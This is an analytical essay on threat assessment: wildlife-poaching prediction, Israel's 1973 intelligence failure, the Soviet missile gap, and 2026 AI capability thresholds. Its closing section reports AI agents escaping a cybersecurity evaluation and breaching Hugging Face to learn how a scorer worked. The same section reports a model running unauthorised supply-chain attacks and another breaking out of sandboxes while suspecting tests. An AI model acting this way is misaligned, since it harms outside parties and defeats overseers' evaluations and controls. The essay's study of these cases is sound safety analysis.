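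Poachers also leave far more evidence than terrorists. In Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, rangers remove more than 1,000 wire snares a year. PAWS, a program from the same research group, uses such records to predict where poachers will set their next snares, then plans patrols. It does not assume that poachers always make the best choice. According to *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), PAWS divides each park into one-kilometre squares and estimates the risk in each from features such as animal density, rivers, roads and villages. It also includes how much rangers patrolled the square in the previous three months, because poachers may avoid places where they have recently seen patrols.

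The records are biased because rangers find snares only where they look. A square with no recorded snares may be safe, or rangers may have missed the snares or never visited. If the program treated every such square as safe, it would keep sending patrols to the same places and the error would never be corrected. PAWS therefore gives less weight to an empty record from a square that rangers hardly patrolled, but full weight to any snare they found, however short the patrol.

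In the first field test, rangers searched two rarely patrolled areas of Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda where the program predicted poaching. They found three sets of snares in a month, more than in 91% of earlier months. Xu and colleagues consider this test inconclusive because it had no control group. In a second test, lasting eight months, rangers patrolled 27 areas without concentrating on the dangerous ones. They found ten times as many snares per kilometre where predicted risk was high as where it was low. Xu and colleagues still thought this test limited because only 9% of its areas were high-risk. They then ran larger tests in Murchison Falls and in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. In Srepok, where 72 rangers patrol 4,300 square kilometres by motorbike, the rangers removed more than 1,000 snares in one month.

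These tests show that PAWS can find snares, which saves animals directly, but not whether poachers set fewer snares afterwards or moved them elsewhere. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) reports that rangers in a similar project in China found 22 snares in two days in October 2017, on routes they had rarely patrolled but where the model predicted poaching. Over the next four months, they found only seven in 34 patrols. The rangers attributed the drop mainly to a national crackdown on poaching, which would have happened without the model. But the figures would have been the same if poachers had noticed the new patrols and moved their snares. To tell which had happened, the rangers would have had to search places where the model did not predict poaching.

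## Israel in 1973 and the American estimates of Soviet missiles

Intelligence agencies have to estimate both an opponent's capability and his intention. In October 1973 Israeli analysts saw the Egyptian and Syrian armies gather at the front lines but judged that they did not intend to attack. Between 1957 and 1961 American analysts made the opposite error and estimated that the Soviet Union had many times more long-range missiles than it did. In both cases the analysts filled gaps in their estimate of capability or intention with guesses based on the other.

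### Why Israel expected no war

In the war of June 1967, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within hours, then captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria. Israeli military intelligence came to believe that Egypt would not go to war again until it could prevent a repetition, which required enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the main airfields. It also believed that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the surprise attack of 1973, described these beliefs, which Israelis called "the conception".

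The conception began as a fair account of Egyptian thinking. A highly placed source in Cairo had told Israel that President Anwar Sadat wanted long-range bombers and missiles before he would fight. But in late 1972 Sadat settled on a smaller war that did not need them. His army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of the far bank under cover of anti-aircraft missiles, to force Israel to negotiate. According to *The Mossad Did Its Part*, published by the Israeli counter-terrorism institute ICT, reports that reached Israel before the attack put the first objective only ten kilometres east of the canal.

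The same account holds that the conception had failed even by its own criteria. In 1972 and 1973 the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, passed on hundreds of reports about the Egyptian and Syrian military build-up. Some showed that Egypt now had long-range bombers with air-to-surface missiles, and Scud missiles that could deter Israel from striking deep inside Egypt. As its title shows, the account takes a side in the long quarrel between the Mossad and military intelligence, but the Agranat Commission also found that the conception had become obsolete before the war.

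Some writers think the commission made too much of the conception. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* argues that analysts must always choose between alternatives, and that a flexible working assumption that turns out wrong is not a dogma. This is a reasonable defence of having the assumption, but it does less to explain why analysts kept it through the first week of October.

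### A false alarm in spring and an exercise in autumn

In April 1973 Israel received warnings that Egypt would attack in May. Major-General Eliyahu Zeira, the director of military intelligence, thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, raised the army's readiness, called up some reservists and formed new units earlier than planned. The alert lasted until August and cost millions of dollars. No attack came, and Zeira's reputation rose.

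The outcome was weaker evidence for his judgement than it seemed. Sadat may have planned an attack for May and then postponed it, and Israel's preparations may have given him another reason to wait. Nobody could observe a war that mobilisation had prevented, just as nobody could count the gunmen whom the Los Angeles patrols may have deterred.

Egypt called up its reservists and sent them home several times during 1973, and held large exercises near the canal. When its army gathered there in the autumn, Israeli analysts took this for another exercise. According to Ynetnews, Elazar later told the commission that military intelligence had been certain it was an exercise, partly because it knew how earlier ones had gone. Analysts explained the Syrian build-up as defensive.

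Egypt also hid the planned attack from its own forces. Two days before it began, at least 93% of Egyptian officers did not know it was coming, according to commission records cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. An Israeli spy among those officers could have sincerely reported that he was on an exercise.

Other evidence pointed to war. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* reports that on 1 and 3 October a lieutenant in the intelligence branch of Israel's Southern Command gave papers describing Egypt's war preparations to his superior. The Soviet Union then began flying the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* reports that the commission's chairman, Shimon Agranat, later wrote to Zeira that Zeira had failed to disclose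 this intelligence fully.

On Friday 5 October military intelligence began to doubt its assessment but still called the probability of war "low", and even "lower than low". At about 4.30 the next morning, Yom Kippur, Zeira reported that war would begin at 18.00. It began at about 14.00, so Israel had nine and a half hours to call up an army made up mostly of reservists. Israel eventually drove back both attacks, but 2,688 of its soldiers died in the war.

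### When a low probability justifies mobilising

Egypt's past exercises were the kind of record a peacetime model uses. Suppose Egypt holds 20 exercises for every real attack, and the exercises and attacks look the same from across the canal. An analyst who says "exercise" every time is right 20 times out of 21. The chance of war each time is 1 in 21, or nearly 5%, which many people would call low.

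Whether 5% is low enough to ignore depends on the costs. Suppose that a mobilisation costs $10 million and that being caught unprepared adds $2 billion to the cost of a war (both figures are invented). Mobilising is then worthwhile whenever the chance of war exceeds 10/2,000, or 0.5%. Mobilising all 21 times would cost $210 million, while never mobilising would cost $2 billion per war. Zeira's estimate could therefore have been accurate and still have been a bad reason to keep the reservists at home.

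An opponent can exploit this rule too. If he held more than 200 exercises for each attack, mobilising for all of them would do Israel more harm than a surprise attack. He has to pay for his exercises, but he chooses when to hold them, and each call-up takes Israeli workers from their jobs. A partial mobilisation costs less than a full one and still leaves some forces in place if the analysts are wrong.

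### What the Agranat Commission found

The commission gave three reasons for the intelligence failure. Analysts had held stubbornly to the conception, and because of it they had explained away an enemy deployment of unprecedented size. Zeira had also assured the army that he could always give enough warning of an all-out attack for an orderly call-up, and the commission found no grounds for that assurance.

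Commanders outside the intelligence branch relied on that promise, so they had no properly detailed plan for the regular army to hold off a surprise attack by Egypt and Syria together without the reserves.

The commission found that Elazar should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of the week, to keep Israeli forces in proportion to those across the lines, and an extensive one by Friday morning, "even assuming that the enemy's intentions were still not clear". It thus treated the size and readiness of the enemy's forces as enough reason to mobilise.

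The Agranat Commission recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's chief of research. It cleared the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, of direct responsibility and praised the prime minister, Golda Meir, for ordering full mobilisation on the Saturday morning. She nevertheless resigned just over a week after the report appeared, according to the Center for Israel Education's *Full Agranat Report Released*. The commission also noted that only one body in Israel evaluated intelligence, so the cabinet had no second opinion to compare with Zeira's.

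Israeli analysts had no direct view of Sadat's intentions in October 1973. They inferred them from his apparent lack of bombers, which they gave more weight than the divisions on the canal. Israel's mistake therefore wasn't simply that it looked at intentions instead of capabilities.

### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies had to estimate how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have in the coming years. Their estimates led many Americans to expect a dangerous Soviet lead, which became known as the "missile gap". CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) gives the main figures.

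| Date of estimate | Estimated Soviet force | Period |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | September 1961 |

Even the last figure was somewhat high, so the February 1960 projection was at least 5.6 times too large (140/25). According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Soviet Union had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960, and never had more in service than the United States during the supposed gap.

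Counting launchers instead of missiles improved the estimates, because a country can fire only as many missiles at once as it has launchers. An internal history by the CIA (1975) dates the change to the estimates of late 1959, when analysts recognised that the number of launchers mattered more than the total number of missiles.

American analysts had good evidence about the Soviet missile itself, because they could monitor its test flights, but very little about its production or deployment. In a briefing note he drafted in February 1961, Sherman Kent wrote that the evidence was so fragmentary that the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the threat was too serious for them to refuse.

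The analysts therefore based their estimates on what the Soviet Union could build. The Arms Control Association blames the error on this, and on the public comparing those projections with the number of missiles the United States actually planned to deploy. Defence Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress in January 1960 that earlier figures had dealt with "theoretical Soviet capability", and that the new ones described what the Soviet Union would probably do.

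That explanation is incomplete, because the figure of 140 to 200 was one of the new, probable ones. To move from "could" to "would", analysts had to assume what Soviet leaders wanted. They reasoned that the missile was very valuable to Soviet strategy, that American bomber bases would be most exposed in mid-1961, and that a sensible Soviet government would hurry to exploit this. They later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of the first missiles, which were too cumbersome to deploy widely, and to wait for a better design. British analysts, who worked from much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions, estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately but did worse on medium-range missiles.

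The lack of sightings could not correct the error either. The Soviet Union was vast and American coverage of it was poor, so the analysts decided that missiles might be deployed even though they had no firm evidence of it. This was reasonable, since finding no missiles in a small part of the country is only weak evidence that there are none elsewhere. But it also meant that hardly anything could lower the estimate until the coverage improved.

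Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the number mattered less than what Americans believed. He was exaggerating the strength of a weak missile force, unlike Sadat, who hid his plan to use a strong army.

### How photographs settled the numbers

The first successful American spy satellite mission, in August 1960, reduced the uncertainty about Soviet missiles. But according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, only a mission in late 1961 definitively proved that unexplored parts of Siberia were not full of missiles.

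By September 1961 analysts had identified three launch complexes under construction and thought they had good coverage of more than half the areas where such sites were most likely. Their new estimate, reproduced in the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), sharply cut the number of ICBM launchers but supported the earlier figures for medium-range missiles. It put the number of Soviet medium-range launchers at 250 to 300, most within range of Europe.

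The head of Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating that the Soviet Union had about 50 ICBM launchers in mid-1961 and would have 250 by mid-1963, when the majority expected 75 to 125. One of his four main reasons was that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial ICBM capability. Israeli analysts would later reason in the opposite direction, inferring a peaceful intention from a missing capability. His service, which operated America's bombers and long-range missiles, also stood to gain from a large Soviet threat. Army intelligence, which had no such stake, often dissented in favor of lower estimates.

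### Team B

After the missile gap, American analysts made the opposite mistake, and in the 1960s they repeatedly forecast fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union went on to build. By the mid-1970s critics accused the CIA of complacency. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let three outside panels, which became known as Team B, write competing estimates from the same secret evidence the agency's own analysts used. Two panels studied missile accuracy and air defence, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims.

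Pipes's panel argued that the agency counted weapons and paid too little attention to their purpose. It also accused analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The panel concluded from Soviet military writing, Russian history and the pattern of Soviet weapons programmes that Soviet leaders sought superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, not merely to deter one.

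The complaint about mirror-imaging was fair, because the analysts of 1960 had assumed that Soviet leaders shared an American planner's view of the best moment to build missiles. But the panel used its own view of Soviet aims to fill gaps in the evidence about Soviet weapons. It found no sign of a working Soviet system for detecting American submarines by means other than sound, yet suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one unnoticed. It also expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number.

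The agency's regular estimates were also too high in this period. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since 1976, the year of the exercise. An internal review in 1989 found that its estimates from 1974 to 1986 had consistently exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. After the Soviet collapse, researchers working for the Pentagon interviewed former Soviet officers and officials and concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly the fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders. Team B had been right that the Soviet military planned seriously for nuclear war, but the American military did too, and such planning is weak evidence that a country wants to start a war.

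Adding a second group of analysts does not guarantee a better estimate. The Agranat Commission thought Israel had suffered because only one body evaluated its intelligence. The United States already had several such bodies when it added a group of outsiders in 1976, but officials had picked these outsiders largely because they already distrusted the existing estimates.

### Singer's formula

Military analysts often define threat as capability times intent. In Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, the formula is traced to a 1958 paper on disarmament by the political scientist J. David Singer. He wrote it as

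threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent.

Singer's version multiplies an opponent's estimated capability by its estimated intent, so the perceived threat is zero if either estimate is zero. Later users who drop the words "perception" and "estimated" tend to forget that the formula describes how threatening an opponent appears. Britain's nuclear weapons could destroy American cities, but Americans do not feel threatened because they put Britain's intent at zero. Governments can therefore reduce fear by giving up weapons or by improving relations.

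The formula also shows how an estimate can go wrong, roughly as Israel's did in October 1973. If an analyst scores both terms from 0 to 1 and puts intent at 0.02, the threat can never exceed 0.02, however many divisions arrive at the canal. When Egypt doubles its forces and capability rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the product rises from 0.008 to 0.016, and both figures look negligible.

An analyst who multiplies capability by intent can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose he puts Soviet capability at 0.8 and intent at 0.25, which gives a threat of 0.2. He then decides that nobody would build so many missiles without meaning to use them, and raises intent to 0.5. The threat doubles to 0.4, although he has learned nothing new. If he next raises his estimate of hidden missiles because the Soviet Union now seems more hostile, the threat rises again. To avoid this, he needs evidence of intent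 that does not come from counting weapons.

### What leaders and agencies pay attention to

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo examined where such evidence comes from in practice. Her study *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) draws on interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. It covers British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

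She tested three explanations of how governments judge an opponent's long-term aims. The first was that they look at its military strength. The second was that they look at actions a state would be unlikely to take if it were only pretending, such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty. The third, which fitted best, was that different people attend to different signals, depending on their beliefs and jobs.

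Political leaders relied heavily on vivid personal impressions. Neville Chamberlain trusted the assurances Hitler had given him in person until Germany invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia in March 1939. Carter came home from a summit in June 1979 believing that he and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, understood each other. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, he said that nothing else during his presidency had changed his view of Soviet goals so much. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw the invasion as an aberration with mainly defensive motives. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had decided months earlier that the Soviet Union was determined to expand.

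Intelligence agencies inferred intentions mainly from the weapons they counted. In April 1938 Britain's Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and throughout the 1930s they assumed that Germany would not risk war until it was ready. Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. Israel's conception in 1973 rested on the same inference, that an opponent who is not ready by the defender's standards will not attack.

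By contrast, American agencies in the late 1970s expected Soviet policy to grow more aggressive as Soviet forces grew. Yarhi-Milo found that their estimates were sometimes circular because analysts projected Soviet forces from assumptions about Soviet intentions, then inferred intentions from the projected forces.

She did not try to establish whether leaders or agencies judged the opponent more accurately. Chamberlain's impressions misled him badly, but Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped persuade him, against his defence secretary's advice, that Soviet aims had changed, and few historians would now say he was wrong.

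### The case for planning on capabilities, and the case against

Armies are hard to hide. Yarhi-Milo quotes the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, who points out that forces live in large numbers in identifiable garrisons and have to exercise from time to time. George Tenet, a former CIA director, said that intelligence is always better at "counting heads than divining what is going on inside them".

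Capabilities also change more slowly than plans. In 1961 a Soviet launch complex took about two years to build, while Sadat could change his plans just by deciding to. Capabilities are harder to fake, too, because a government can lie about its intentions with words alone but has to build something to fake an army. Khrushchev could fake his missile force with words only because nobody could yet observe what he had built.

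The main argument against planning on capabilities is that almost everyone can do serious harm. Any driver in a city could steer into a crowd, so a police force that ranked people by capability would rank all drivers equally and not know whom to watch. Governments face the same problem with friendly nuclear powers, and they solve it by judging intent, usually without realizing it.

Preparing for everything an opponent could do can also make him more dangerous. If one state arms because its neighbour might attack, the neighbour sees a growing army and arms in turn, even if neither wanted war. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. By 1962 the United States had far more missiles that could reach the Soviet Union than the Soviet Union had that could reach the United States. Khrushchev tried to close that gap by sending medium-range missiles, of which he had plenty, to Cuba. Defences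 that are useless for attack, such as concrete shelters for aircraft, provoke opponents less.

### When to rely on each kind of estimate

A defender needs to know less about an opponent's intentions if he can respond faster than the opponent can prepare. If a launch complex takes two years to build and satellites photograph the likely sites every few months, a government can wait until it sees construction before responding, without a theory of what Soviet leaders want. Waiting this way requires an actual count and a stated figure for how much of the territory the search has covered. Without the photographs, as in 1960, a "capability" estimate is largely a guess about intentions.

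Israel could not wait in this way. By October 1973 the Egyptian army was already at the canal and could attack sooner than Israel could call up its reserves. The army's capability had been clear for months, so Israel could not use it to predict when an attack would come. Israel had to keep enough regular troops at the front to hold off an attack, accept frequent false alarms, or rely on a judgement of Sadat's intentions.

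Such a judgement deserves more trust when it rests on sources close to the decision and on evidence independent of the force count, and when analysts have said in advance what would change their minds. It should also rest on recent information, because a correct report of Sadat's thinking in 1971 could be out of date by 1973. The confidence required depends on the stakes, as with the threshold of 5/7 in the airport example, and a country that a surprise attack could cripple needs very high confidence. Even then it needs a plan in case the judgement is wrong, such as a line that the regular army can hold alone until the reserves arrive.

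## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

Companies that build the most capable AI models know little about who might misuse their models, so they plan mainly around what the models can do. OpenAI and Anthropic publish safety frameworks that tie safeguards to capability. Under these frameworks, a model that could help someone make a weapon or break into a power company's computers needs stronger protection even if the developer knows of nobody planning such an attack.

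### How a threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. A developer tests each new model on difficult tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and asks experts to judge the results. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to apply the matching safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers or limiting who can use it.

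OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The April 2025 version has two thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them with no human involved. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

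Once a model is rated Critical, OpenAI has to protect it during development, because someone could steal it before release or it could do damage during testing. OpenAI's rules also call for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

### OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it acted autonomously. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. If it had waited until then to act, it would have run the model under weaker controls for another 25 days.

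The evidence for the rating came from benchmarks and experts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released Astra two days later but limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The company also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

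OpenAI resumed its largest paused training run, for future versions of Astra, on 28 August, four days before it confirmed the rating. It said new safety and security requirements were in place by then, which would satisfy its own rule. But the company wrote those requirements, judged whether it had met them and decided when to resume. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing required.

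Critical ratings soon became common. In late October OpenAI rated GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheap model that operates desktop software, Critical and released it to paying users with the protections it had built for Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed in November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the default limits on cyber requests for both and admitted that this made them less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

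The same article mentions tests by the security firm Irregular in which no model successfully attacked a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. These results do not contradict the Critical rating, because the definition requires success against "many" well-protected systems, not all of them. The definition leaves the company to decide how many are enough and how well protected they must be.

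### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of online notes on the policy, defines the first, CB-1, as a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use existing weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons that only a few specialists could design.

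Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. For the more capable Mythos 5, Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5* reaches the same conclusion but calls it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

In November 2026 Anthropic kept a still stronger model, Mythos 5.2, below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes results from an exercise in which teams of experts worked with the model. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without it, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 on this evidence, so is Opus 5.5, which belongs at CB-1 with Opus 5 and the smaller Sonnet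 5.5.

Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but complained that Anthropic had not said what score would have changed it. Scores could therefore keep rising from one model to the next without forcing a decision. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the earlier Mythos 5.1, noted that the verdict on that model depended heavily on exercises with human participants. These exercises are slow to run, and the newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

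According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet. A threshold gives outsiders less assurance if the company can reword it when its models get close.

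OpenAI tightened its controls because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, whereas Anthropic judged that its model had not crossed CB-2, although it found the question hard to settle. If wrongly clearing a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as wrongly restricting a safe one, a developer should restrict any model with more than about a 1% chance of being over the threshold. When a judgement about the threshold is "much less clear" than before, the chance is probably higher than 1%.

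The practical difference is smaller than this suggests, because Anthropic already restricts these models heavily. It sells the Mythos versions mainly to organisations it has vetted, and the public versions, called Fable, block most biology research. But safeguards work only while they are on, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic left the filters off for contractors for 11 months.

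### Novices in a laboratory

A model that answers expert questions well may still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading AI models, without safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet.

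Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. Too few people in either group succeeded for this comparison on its own to show much about AI's effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times what it was without AI.

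Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around much higher success rates, of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it could easily have missed an increase in completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI. They also got further through 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

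The trial is good evidence that a model's high test scores can overstate how much it helps a novice. Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to finish, five times the actual figure, and both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The trial also studied novices, so it has little bearing on CB-2, which is about help for experts.

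### What skilled attackers have done

Skilled attackers already use AI. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group that it believed worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, although Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that state-backed research groups were among those involved.

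Anthropic's cases show that capable people try to misuse the models, which no laboratory trial can show. They do not measure uplift, the increase in expected harm that the model causes, because there was no control group to show what the spies or the scientists would have achieved without the model. A state's hackers might have broken into the same organisations with a larger staff. Hong and colleagues had a control group, but they did not study real attackers.

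Tests can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That result puts the model's success rate on the network above 78%, with 95% confidence.

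Real companies may be harder or easier to attack than AISI's test network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that helped the model: AISI had turned off the model's safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the model a better starting position than AISI had intended. But the network had none of the old, neglected systems that real attackers look for, and AISI thought a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

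### The case for counting attackers

Of the three components of risk (threat, vulnerability and consequence), capability tests mainly measure how much a model raises vulnerability, the chance that an attempt to cause harm succeeds. A capability threshold doesn't account for how many people would make such an attempt or what they want.

Suppose an attempted attack has a 1% chance of success without help from an AI model and a 1.4% chance with it. If ten groups each try once a year, the model adds 0.04 successful attacks a year, or one every 25 years. If 1,000 groups try, it adds four a year. The model's test scores and the safeguards they trigger are the same in both cases, although the added risk is a hundred times greater in the second.

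A developer that knew how many attempts attackers make, and why, could therefore set its safeguards more sensibly. A spy who wants documents calls for different precautions from a group that wants mass casualties. The benefit could be large, because safeguards obstruct many honest users. When Anthropic refined the filters on Fable 5.2, it recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests than with the previous version.

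Data on attackers are poor. Developers see only the misuse they detect, so a careful attacker may never appear in their records. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who could not otherwise make chemical or biological weapons, but said it was uncertain about weapons development by such people. Intelligence agencies know more, but they have misjudged the intentions of states, which are easier to watch than small groups.

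The model may also increase the number of attackers. If another ten groups try because the model can help them, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.1 a year (10 × 1%) to 0.28 (20 × 1.4%). The model then adds 0.18 successful attacks a year, 4.5 times as many as a developer would calculate by assuming there were still ten groups. Developers cannot estimate this effect from past attempts, because the new groups had no reason to try before.

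Information about intentions is more useful when it concerns a particular customer. OpenAI trains its models to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and both companies vet organisations that want fuller access to cyber tools. The companies therefore base the strength of their general safeguards on a model's capability, and use evidence about the user to decide who may work without some of them. Vetting also has a weakness, since the scientists whom Anthropic blocked might well have passed a check of their qualifications.

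### What a model can do and what it tends to do

OpenAI's plan for Astra covers harm from malicious users and from the model's own unauthorised actions. To assess the risk of unauthorised actions, the developer needs to know the model's propensities, or what it tends to do when it has the opportunity. If a model fails every dangerous task, its developer can argue that the model is unable to do serious harm, whatever its propensities. Once the model passes those tasks, the developer needs evidence about how it behaves.

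In July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its cybersecurity evaluations. No malicious user had asked for the attack. METR, a non-profit that studies AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

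Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, the agents were most dangerous inside the company, where people were measuring their capabilities.

AISI then ran Astra in a simulation, with the filters against cyber misuse turned off, to test whether it would attack targets outside its assignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unauthorised attack on other people's software in 29.2% of runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

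Unclear instructions may explain part of this. In an earlier AISI exercise, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and OpenAI noted that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet. But when AISI rewrote the instructions in its simulation to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

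OpenAI's own test had ranked the two models in the opposite order. It used the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach and gave each model a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Both results may be correct, because they concern different situations and a model can learn to avoid one kind of misconduct but still engage in another.

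OpenAI's count of zero failures therefore holds only for situations like the ones it tested, as with any unbroken run of successes. Six days after release, OpenAI added a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI likewise said that searching for kinds of failure not seen in earlier models is an urgent and open problem.

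A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened enclosure, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the enclosure in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did.

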